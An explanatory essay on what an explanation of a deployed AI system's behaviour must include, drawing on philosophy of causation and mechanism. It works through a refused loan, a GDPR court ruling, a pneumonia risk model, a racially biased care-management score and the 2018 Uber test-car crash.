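# What an explanation of a deployed AI system's behaviour must include

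## What counts as explaining an AI system's behaviour

Explaining an AI system's behaviour means giving an account of why the system did one thing rather than another, or of how it does what it does. Machine learning, the method behind most current AI, makes such accounts hard to give. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules that turn an input into an output. In machine learning, developers choose a general design, a learning procedure, and the data and feedback to learn from. The procedure then sets the numerical parameters, often billions of them, on which every output depends. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers therefore only partly decide how the system solves its problem. They may also be unable to tell what any single parameter contributes. Listing the parameter values does not solve this, because developers usually have them all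 already and are often the first to ask for more explanation.

Philosophers of science have long argued over what an explanation must contain, mostly when thinking about physics, biology and the brain. Much of what they worked out also applies to AI systems.

### A refused loan

Zednik borrows an example from Tomsett and colleagues in which a bank uses machine learning to judge loan applications. The bank trains a model on earlier customers' income, age and address, and on whether they repaid. Given a new applicant's details, the model returns a risk score. Suppose a woman applies and scores 0.794, and the bank turns down everyone above 0.75. Why did the bank refuse her?

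The right explanation depends on what she is comparing the refusal with. If she is asking why she was refused a loan rather than given one, a good answer may be her income, because with another €6,000 a year her score would have come out under the limit. If she is asking why she was refused when her brother-in-law, who earns the same, got his loan, the answer must be something other than income, such as her address. If she is asking why the bank refused her this year after accepting an identical application last year, neither income nor address can explain it. The explanation may be that the bank lowered its limit from 0.80, a decision in which the model had no part. A regulator might ask why the model treats her address as risky at all, and answering that would require looking at the earlier customers who lived there.

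An explanation's *contrast* is the alternative it rules out. All the answers above can be true of the same refusal, but each is useless to someone with a different contrast in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which brings findings from the social sciences to AI, makes the related point that the answer to a why-question depends heavily on the level at which someone asks it. It therefore warns that researchers should make clear which level their interpretability work addresses.

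### Difference-makers and interventions

The claim that her income explains the refusal is causal. The account of causal claims that best suits engineered systems defines causes in terms of manipulation. Roughly, C is a cause of E if changing C in the right way would change E. The philosopher James Woodward built a theory on this idea, and according to the review of his *Making Things Happen* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he considers the possibility of intervention essential to both causation and explanation. A *difference-maker* is a factor that would change the behaviour in question if it were changed while the relevant others stayed fixed. For Hitchcock and Woodward, something counts as an explanation if it answers what-if-things-had-been-different questions, which lets us say what the outcome depended on.

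Most of the difficulty lies in the words "in the right way". A low barometer reading predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both, but turning the needle doesn't cause a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* expresses this difference with the do operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Let X be the reading and Y the storm. P(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y) because a low reading is evidence of a coming storm, while P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y) because setting the needle by hand doesn't affect the weather.

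Placebos set a subtler trap. An experimenter gives patients a drug and they recover because somebody treated them, though the drug itself does nothing. Woodward's definition of an intervention guards against both mistakes. An intervention I on X, with respect to Y, has to meet four conditions:

- I alone fixes the value of X, which cuts X off from its usual causes;
- I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X;
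- nothing that causes I affects Y by such a route either;
- I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from those on the path that runs from I through X to Y.

When engineers delete a line from an AI system's written instructions to see whether it mattered, they also shorten the instructions. If the behaviour changes, the shorter length may be the cause. A better experiment replaces the line with a neutral one of the same length, which acts as a placebo.

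The size of an effect is then the difference Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B), where X is set first to x and then to x′ while the background circumstances B stay fixed. If the applicant's score is 0.794 with a recorded income of €24,000, and 0.731 with €30,000 and nothing else changed, the effect is 0.063, which is enough to bring her under the limit. The background matters because trained networks are nonlinear, so the same €6,000 increase might not change the score of an applicant with another address. Where outputs are partly random, as with most chatbots, the definition compares averages, and a single changed output after a single change proves little.

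Why insist on changing things, when a bank has years of past decisions to study? Because such records can fit two causal stories equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an abstract example that works for the loan too. Let X be 1 for an applicant born abroad and 0 for anyone else, Y the applicant's income and Z the risk score, with U and V standing for everything unmeasured. On one story,

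Y = aX + U

Z = bX + cY + V

so that birthplace and income both move the score. Put the first equation into the second and it becomes

Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V

which, read as a causal claim, makes birthplace the only measured cause of the score. Both stories imply exactly the same correlations between X, Y and Z. They disagree about what happens when somebody edits the income. On one, the score moves by c for every unit of income; on the other it stays where it was. For a charge of discrimination, the telling case is b = 0. Scores then differ by birthplace, by ac on average, purely because incomes do. An examiner who changes the birthplace on a test application and holds the income fixed will see no change at all. (Whether the bank may lawfully rely on income in that situation is a separate question.)

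On the interventionist view, omissions can also be causes. If watering a plant would have saved it, the gardener's failure to water it was a cause of its death. Omissions are not causes on theories that require a continuous physical process between cause and effect. The interventionist view is more useful for AI systems, because a missing check or a sentence missing from the instructions can be what made the difference.

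### Mechanisms

Somebody can know that income makes the difference without knowing how. Explaining how means describing the *mechanism* that produces the behaviour. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the standard definition of mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end condition. One of its examples is the signal between two nerve cells. The first cell releases molecules, the molecules drift across a gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, and the second cell's voltage changes. If nobody can say what activity connects one stage of a description to the next, the explanation is incomplete at that point.

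Mechanisms contain other mechanisms. The opening of a sodium channel is one step in the change of a cell's voltage, which is one step in the signal between cells, which is a step in almost everything a brain does. Similarly, the bank's loan procedure includes an online form, a program that turns the form into numbers, the model, a rule with a limit in it, and a clerk. Inside the model, layers of simple units pass numbers forward, and beneath those layers, processors do multiplications. According to Machamer and colleagues, an explanation stops at whatever a given field takes as unproblematic. Molecular biologists, for example, rarely go down to quantum physics, although some anomaly might one day force them to.

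William Bechtel and his co-authors studied how scientists find mechanisms, and Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies their account to neural networks (XAI is short for explainable AI). The scientist first breaks a phenomenon down into component operations and a system into component parts (decomposition), then assigns the operations to the parts (localisation). An optional last step, recomposition, puts the pieces back together in a working model. Rabiza's main example is an OpenAI project in which Cammarata and colleagues traced how an image classifier detects curves and set out to rebuild the inferred procedure in a new network.

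Explaining a system through its parts is easiest when the system is *nearly decomposable*, with parts that interact much more strongly within themselves than with one another. Nobody designed the parts of a trained network, and a single artificial neuron seldom has a job that anyone can name. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of internal activity that they claim stand for something in the input or the world, and for *circuits*, sets of components that they claim carry out one task. Those claims need evidence that shows which parts do what. It is easy to call a network a mechanism without showing this, especially since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes, mechanists have generally declined to give necessary and sufficient conditions for being one.

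### Marr's levels and the four questions

Levels can be parts within parts, but in 1982 the vision scientist David Marr proposed another kind that cognitive scientists still use. His three levels are different descriptions of the same system. The computational level describes the system's goal as a transformation from inputs to outputs. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the procedure it uses to turn one into the other. The implementational level describes the physical material that carries out the procedure. Zednik turns these levels into four questions for AI.

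| Question | Marr's level | What an answer describes | In the loan system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | computational | the mapping *f* from input states to output states | the risk value for each combination of income, birth date and address |
| Why does it do that? | computational | the regularity *f′* in the world that *f* tracks | how income, age and neighbourhood go with repayment |
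| How does it do it? | algorithmic | the states and steps between input and output | categories that the model forms by combining inputs |
| Where does it do it? | implementational | the physical parts that carry out the steps | the processors, and the country they stand in |

The "why" row is surprising because the answer depends on things outside the system. Inside the computer, 0.794 is only a number. It explains something to the bank once somebody connects it with actual people and money, and for Zednik, someone who asks a why-question wants that connection. The answer shows that *f*, the system's own mapping, corresponds to *f′*, a regularity between the things in the world that the inputs and outputs represent. Finding that regularity requires studying the environment in which the system learned or the one in which people now use it. If Zednik is right, many people can have the explanation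 they need without looking inside the system, though much of the discussion of black boxes assumes that explaining requires it.

He illustrates this with an old story, which he calls probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network sorted the photographs correctly by detecting the weather. Someone who knew only the values of *f* on those photographs would have found nothing wrong with the network.

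The story also shows a weakness in looking out. In the photographs, allegiance and weather were perfectly correlated, so both regularities fitted *f* equally well, and studying the environment could not show which one the network had learned. Zednik suggests using heatmaps, images that mark the pixels to which a technique assigns most of the responsibility for an output. If the marked pixels look like clouds, the network may have learned to detect the weather. He similarly explains why a network read a handwritten digit as 2 rather than 7 with a heatmap whose marked pixels look like a 2. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it relies on a person recognising the shape, and Zednik grants that networks often track features that nobody would recognise. Testing the network on a photograph of a friendly tank on an overcast day would show more quickly which regularity it had learned.

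*f′* also changes over time. Suppose the applicant's neighbourhood has prospered since the bank collected its records. The model still tracks the old regularity, so an explanation of why it misjudges her has to cite both the learning environment and the *deployment environment*, which is everything outside the system that affects it in use.

How-questions and where-questions call for looking inside the model. *Interpretability methods* do so by examining or altering its internal activity or weights, while *behavioural analysis* varies the inputs or circumstances and records the outputs. An experiment by Hupkes and colleagues, described by Zednik, shows that outputs alone can fail to reveal which procedure a model uses. A network learned to evaluate expressions such as (5−((2−3)+7)), reading from left to right. One possible procedure works out each bracket as it closes: 2−3 is −1, −1+7 is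 6, 5−6 is −1. Another drops the brackets, flips the signs where needed and keeps a running total: 5−2 is 3, 3+3 is 6, 6−7 is −1. Both give the same result, but just after the symbol 3, the bracket-by-bracket procedure should be holding −1 and the running total should be 6. The experimenters trained secondary networks to read the main network's internal activity at each symbol, and the readings matched the running total better.

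A reading of that kind shows that information is present, but finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention. Bau and colleagues intervened on a network that generates pictures of churches. They found units whose activity correlated with trees, switched those units off, and the trees disappeared from the pictures. Researchers call this *ablation*. Without work like this, Marr's levels add little. As *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes, anyone can call a trained network's internal vectors its representations and its entire computation its algorithm without learning what the vectors represent.

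### The model and the deployed system

In the loan example, the model does most of the work that needs explaining. A modern chatbot has more to it, and the following can all affect what it puts on the screen:

- the weights, which are the learned parameters of the network; in a language model, the network takes in text and returns probabilities for the next fragment of text;
- the sampling and serving software, which picks an actual fragment from those probabilities, over and over, and spreads users' requests across many machines;
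- the system prompt, standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text;
- tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, together with the *scaffold*, the program around the model that gives it access to them, keeps a memory and lets it take repeated turns;
- retrieved text, such as web pages, files or messages, which the software fetches and adds to the input;
- users, with what they type and what they do with the reply.

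Strictly, the *model* is the trained network alone. The *deployed system* is the model plus the software, instructions, tools and settings through which people use it. Users and the documents they provide are part of the deployment environment, even though their text reaches the model in the same stream as the operator's instructions.

The same weights can behave very differently under two system prompts, and a company can change its serving software without changing the weights. If the software caused the behaviour but the explanation cites the model, engineers will retrain a model that was working. Members of the public can usually vary only what they type. For many commercial products, only the company has access to the weights, the serving software and often the system prompt, so it has much of the evidence about why the system failed.

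### Who is asking

Zednik, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, says a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Which elements matter depends on the person's role. In the bank, a teller who types in applications (an operator, in the terms of Tomsett and colleagues) needs to know the system's inputs and outputs, including details such as whether a date of birth starts with the year. The back-office employee who makes the decision (the executor) needs to know that 0.794 means high risk. The applicant (the decision-subject) and the earlier customers (data-subjects) want to know which facts about them counted. Creators have to repair and improve the system, so they need to know how it works and sometimes where in the system a particular step happens. Examiners, such as regulators, need to find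 out whether the model has learned to link a foreign birthplace with risk.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what the law entitles the subject of an automated decision to be told, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a phone contract at €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula. The Court of Justice held instead that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles her to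 a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, however complex the process. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data went into the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to satisfy the duty. For profiling like this, the national court may find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that she must also be able to understand how the process used her data, but the corresponding paragraph of the judgment does not include those words. Trade secrets do not cancel the duty either. A company that invokes them must give the contested information to the competent authority or court, which then weighs the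 interests.

The ruling fits the four questions only in part. Zednik had written that the GDPR lets people like CK ask why-questions but not what-questions. But "a different figure here would have changed the result" is a fact about a small, local part of the input-output mapping *f*, and it can be stated without *f′*. It is also a nearly pure example of a difference-maker. The word "actually" in the ruling means that describing a tidier procedure than the one that produced the refusal does not meet the duty, however easy the description is to follow.

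### Four tests

These ideas give four tests to put to any explanation of what an AI system did.

1. Does it answer a stated contrast? "The model is biased" answers nothing until somebody adds what the model did and what it would otherwise have done. An explanation can also be true and fail here, like the income that explains the refusal but not the brother-in-law's success.

2. Did anyone check it by changing something? The change should come as close as possible to Woodward's conditions, with no side route from the change to the result and, for random outputs, enough repetitions. A plausible story about past records fails, since another story may fit them just as well.

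3. Does it predict behaviour in new conditions? Machamer and colleagues treat a failed prediction as a reason to search the proposed mechanism, or the assumptions about its starting conditions, for the fault. "It recognises enemy tanks" survives every photograph in the original set and fails on the first cloudy day.

4. Does it leave out what makes no difference? Moving the bank's model to another make of processor would leave the score, and so the refusal, as it was. The processor belongs in a complete description of the mechanism and has no place in the answer to the applicant.

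The requirement to leave out detail has the weakest theoretical support. In *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that early versions of interventionism show that high-level factors can be genuine causes but give no reason to prefer a high-level explanation to a detailed physical one. A record of every voltage in the bank's computers could be used to answer the applicant's what-if questions and many others. Specifying the contrast first partly solves this problem, because most of those voltages could have been different without turning the refusal into a loan. How much internal detail an explanation of a trained network should keep is still disputed.

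## Hospital risk scores and the data behind them

Explaining an AI system's behaviour can require more than internal detail. A well-known example is a pneumonia model published in 2015, which people could read from end to end but which still needed further explanation. In 2019, researchers found that a score widely used in the United States was passing over sick Black patients, and they explained why without citing any of its weights. Both explanations depended on how hospitals had treated earlier patients.

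### A pneumonia model that people could read

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which costs less and is safer for people at low risk. Neural networks predicted best. A less accurate method produced readable rules, and according to one of them, patients with a history of asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see, so they decided not to try the networks on patients.

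Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount this history in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and fit a newer kind of model to one of the project's datasets. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and records 46 features of each, such as age, temperature and laboratory results. They built the model for research, and hospitals were not using it.

The model is additive, which means that it scores a patient by summing separate contributions. If p is the probability of death, then

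log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left side is the log-odds of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ depends on one feature and can be drawn as a graph, with the feature along the bottom and points of risk up the side. Each fᵢⱼ depends on two features together and can be drawn as a heat map. With 46 single features and 10 pairs, the model has 56 terms. To score a patient, one reads the points off each graph and heat map, adds them to the baseline and converts the sum s into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^−s).

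A baseline of −2.2, for example, means a risk of about 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which brings the risk to 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, which raises the same patient's risk to at least 30%. If asthma subtracted 0.2 (a figure invented for this example), the 30% would become 26%. Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy, since it ranked patients slightly better than the random forests and logistic regression that Caruana and colleagues tried on the same data.

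In the asthma graph, as in the old rule, asthma wrongly lowered a patient's predicted risk of death. Readers of the model could see exactly how large this effect was and still not know its cause. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which helped them so much that they died at a lower rate than other patients. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Treatment is not among the model's 46 features, so neither explanation appears in the model. Although the example is famous, the evidence for these explanations is limited. The 2015 paper doesn't report how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care or how much it helped, and nobody could ethically test the explanation by withholding that care.

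The do operator from the previous section lets us state the error precisely. The model estimates P(death | asthma), given the care that hospitals provided. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs P(death | asthma, do(send home)). Suppose 90% of asthmatic patients get intensive care and 5% of those die, while 25% of the others die. Overall mortality is then 7%, well below the average for all patients, and a model that predicts 7% is accurate. But if the patients without intensive care are otherwise similar to those who get it, a hospital that relies on the 7% to send people home exposes them to a risk of about 25%.

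Whether the model is wrong depends on how it is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original model correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An explanation of the asthma problem therefore has to include three facts that inspecting the weights could not reveal: asthmatic patients received more intensive care, that care saved lives, and future admission decisions would determine who received it.

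Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. The heart-rate graph looks odd because 91% of patients have a recorded rate of zero, the code for "not measured or assumed normal", and no patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Predicted risk also jumps at age 67, perhaps because retirement changed people's insurance and how soon they saw a doctor, but the graph doesn't show the reason.

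An expert can easily repair the trained model by setting its asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, although the size of the increase can't be estimated from the data. Deleting asthma from the records and retraining would be less reliable. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features changes the remaining graphs, because features are correlated, so another feature such as wheezing might reproduce part of the pattern.

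### A score that predicted cost

The care-management score was a commercial product that health systems were already using. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined how it selected patients for programmes that give people with complex needs more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

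The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and studied its primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 who were insured under certain contracts. Their main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. For patients above the 55th percentile, doctors received a prompt to consider the programme.

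Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. If R is the score and H is health, a score without racial bias in this sense satisfies

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

At every level of the score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

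To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the threshold were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure depends on patients' actual health, which is not available to any algorithm in advance, though it is often quoted as the result of a repaired algorithm.

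The gap arose because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, but users treated the result as a measure of need. As a prediction of cost, it was roughly fair. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The paper lists possible reasons, including distance from care, jobs and childcare that leave no time for appointments, discrimination, and distrust of the health system, but it does not quantify how much each contributes.

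A model can be perfectly accurate and still do this. Suppose two groups of three patients have equal need, with one patient in each group having six chronic conditions, one having four and one having two. Group A has good access to care and costs $2,000 a year per condition, while Group B has worse access and costs $1,200. Costs are the same every year, so a model that copies last year's bill predicts this year's without error.

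| Patient | Conditions | Predicted and actual cost | Rank by cost | Rank by need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | $12,000 | 1 | joint 1 |
| A2 | 4 | $8,000 | 2 | joint 3 |
| B1 | 6 | $7,200 | 3 | joint 1 |
| B2 | 4 | $4,800 | 4 | joint 3 |
| A3 | 2 | $4,000 | 5 | joint 5 |
| B3 | 2 | $2,400 | 6 | joint 5 |

If the programme has two places, both go to group A, and A2 gets in ahead of B1, who is sicker. The model's only parameter is a weight of 1 on last year's bill. That weight is all there is to know about the model's internals, but it doesn't explain why B1 missed out.

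More generally, if cost is k times the number of conditions n, and the model predicts cost perfectly, a patient with score R has n = R/k conditions. At any given score, patients in group B therefore have 2,000/1,200, or about 1.67 times, as many conditions as patients in group A. Predicting cost better cannot change that ratio. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes the underlying error as assuming that cost measures need, when people with the same needs but different access to care will have different past costs.

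Giving the model less information can improve how it ranks patients by need. If it has the number of conditions but not last year's bill, its best prediction for every patient is the average of $1,600 per condition. These predictions get every patient's cost wrong but rank all six patients correctly by need. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) revisits the care-management case with the public data from the 2019 study and concludes that, when only a proxy for the real target is available, leaving out predictors can make a risk score both more accurate and more equitable.

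### Changing the target

The cost explanation has experimental support, unlike the intensive-care story. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients and changed only the label, the quantity that a model learns to predict. The label does roughly what a reward signal does for a chatbot. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. That share was 21.0% when the label was avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

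The manufacturer also repeated the original analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested replacing the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, while keeping the same sample, predictors and training process. This reduced the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%. These figures come from the company's own data, but the researchers had no contact with the company until they had finished their study, and they took no payment from it. In 2019 they hoped that a later version of the product would include the improvement.

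Predicting cost would have done far less harm if hospitals had spent the same on equally sick patients. The model's weights could show how a score depends on last year's claims, and an output in dollars might reveal that the label was cost. Neither could show that Black patients received less care for the same illnesses, or that health systems would use predicted cost to decide who needed help. Those facts answer one of Zednik's why-questions.

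Doctors decided on most referrals and could have corrected some of the error, but they corrected little of it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each band of scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### What later audits found

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, re-examined the 2019 case using the synthetic patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, although nobody had used it that way, and checked the predictions within groups of similar patients. The overall averages nearly matched, at 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. But the score predicted 0.78 too few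 conditions for the sickest third and too many for healthier groups. In the 3% with the most previous conditions and kidney disease, it predicted 4.3 conditions, while the records had 7.7.

The audit found that, overall, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. Part of that gap arose because the score underrated very sick people of both races, and a larger share of Black patients were very sick. The underrated third included 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of White patients' records. A gap between Black and White patients also remained within that third. Modenesi and colleagues also compared two models that differed only in their label. The model trained on cost made errors in the same groups as the commercial score, while the one trained on health had no detectable error in any group. Synthetic records can only approximate the originals,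 but this result agrees with the 2019 experiments.

Replacing cost with another target does not guarantee equal treatment. UC Davis Health (2025) describes a model that it uses to find patients who may need care management before they are hospitalised. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, an evaluation by Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues from the health system and the university, examined the model's predictions for 114,311 people. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, differed by race and neighbourhood, and predicted probabilities of hospitalisation were significantly lower for African American and Hispanic patients than for White patients. The problem was in how the model predicted its own target, whereas the 2019 score had predicted its target, cost, well. Many of the remedies lay outside the model. Gupta and colleagues report that the team set new thresholds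 for contacting patients, trained staff to record data more completely and had them try to reach patients at different times of the month.

The US Veterans Health Administration's Care Assessment Need score uses a logistic regression to estimate a veteran's risk of hospitalisation or death. The model was trained on records from 2016 and has been in use since January 2019. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) publishes the coefficients and uses the original ones to recalculate scores for all veterans in primary care. Because the coefficients are fixed, any drift in performance must come from changes in the patients, their care or the records.

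The score leaves out race, but it may still be racially biased. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (2023) describes an analysis, unpublished at the time, suggesting that the version for one-year mortality identified too few Black veterans as high-risk. Age has the most influence on that version, and Black veterans die younger on average, so a given age may mean a higher risk for them than the model assumes. Anyone can read the coefficient for age, but it does not show this possible difference in risk.

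### Did anyone need to look inside?

Caruana replies that somebody had to read a model to notice the asthma problem. In his 2017 slides, he calls the readability of the rules the key to the discovery. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account of the same work, adds that the old rules contained nothing about chest pain or heart disease. The researchers recognised the patterns involving chest pain and heart disease only when they saw the newer model's graphs, and they now believe that the neural networks of the 1990s had learned them too.

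This historical account is convincing, but the researchers could also have found the asthma problem by testing the neural network directly. They could have taken each patient's record, switched asthma from "yes" to "no", and compared the network's two predictions. Repeating this for all 46 features would have been tedious but feasible. Testing combinations is harder because 46 features make 1,035 pairs, whereas a readable model displays the few pairs it uses. With either method, a doctor has to look at the result and know that asthma is dangerous.

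The usual check, comparing a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, would have missed the problem. Asthmatic patients did die less often, so the pneumonia predictions would have agreed with the recorded deaths. The care-management score likewise agreed with the recorded costs, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that it would therefore have passed a conventional validity test. To expose such an error, an auditor needs a second outcome that the model was not trained to predict. Medical records provided one for the care-management score. For pneumonia, the auditor would have needed data on deaths among asthmatic patients whom hospitals had sent home, but hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients, so there were few such cases. A readable model is especially valuable when the outcome that matters is missing from the records, because experts can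 at least object to a term that makes no medical sense.

In the care-management case, reading the model would probably have helped much less. Race was not an input, and a positive weight on last year's costs would have looked sensible to any doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by comparing scores with health records, but their method required them to suspect race beforehand. The audit by Modenesi and colleagues can locate errors without anyone naming a group first, but in simulations it did poorly when the error depended on a feature unrelated to the outcome.

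Some checks don't require a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a sample of 1,024 patients from the care-management data was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) argues that comparing claims with clinical data before deployment would have exposed the problem with cost.

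Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the disparity because they knew what the algorithm had been trained to predict, which outside auditors of commercial products often don't know. With only the inputs, outputs and health records, they could have measured how much sicker Black patients were than white patients with the same score, but they would have had to guess that training the algorithm to predict cost had caused the disparity.

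## The 2018 Uber test-car crash and a system built in parts

Outside auditors of commercial AI products rarely learn what happened inside them, but the investigators of one fatal crash did, because the developer gave them a record of its software's computations in the seconds before impact. A test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a 2017 Volvo XC90, with an automated driving system that it was still developing. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

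The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, looks for the probable causes of accidents and does not assign blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) examines the crash at levels ranging from individual software rules to Uber's staffing and Arizona's oversight of testing. Much of its evidence came from Uber. Investigators compared the speeds and movements recorded by Uber's system with data from the Volvo's own recorders, and the two sets of data matched, but only Uber's system had recorded how the software classified the woman.

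### The last six seconds

The software worked in stages. The perception stage combined readings from a lidar (a laser scanner), eight radars and eleven cameras. It tracked each object and labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The prediction stage used the label to assign the object a goal, such as continuing along its lane, and combined the goal with the object's past positions to estimate its path. The planning stage then adjusted the car's speed and steering to avoid the predicted paths.

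Whenever an object's label changed, the prediction software discarded its past positions and treated it as new. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The perception software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian, but if it had done so consistently, the prediction software could have used her observed speed to predict that she would cross.

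| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and left lane | none |
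| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | steering plan no longer possible; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane | alert sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | operator takes the wheel |

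(The small drop in speed before the emergency had nothing to do with the woman. The car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction.)

The system reported no sensor failure during the trip, and it detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away. Her successive positions led across the road towards the car's lane, but the software discarded them whenever it changed her label. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use two positions, it still predicted that she would travel along the road like a car or a cyclist, because of the goal it assigned to that label.

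### Three ways the car could have braked

Uber had limited how hard the software could brake. If avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or one that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the software held off braking for one second. Uber called this action suppression and said that it wanted to prevent violent braking after false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. If the car could still avoid the crash within the limits after that second, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If it could not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

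The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what these rules contributed. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If Uber had removed only the delay, the crash would still have counted as unavoidable within the limits, so the alert and gradual slowdown would have come a second earlier. If Uber had kept the delay but allowed hard braking to soften a crash, the brakes would have had 0.2 seconds to work and slowed the car by less than 1 mph. With both changes, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39, because deceleration building up at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With all three changes, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph. The effect of changing one rule therefore depends heavily on the others, which is why the definition of an effect in the first section holds the background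 fixed.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals. The brake module had no rule for choosing between the two systems if both sent braking commands.

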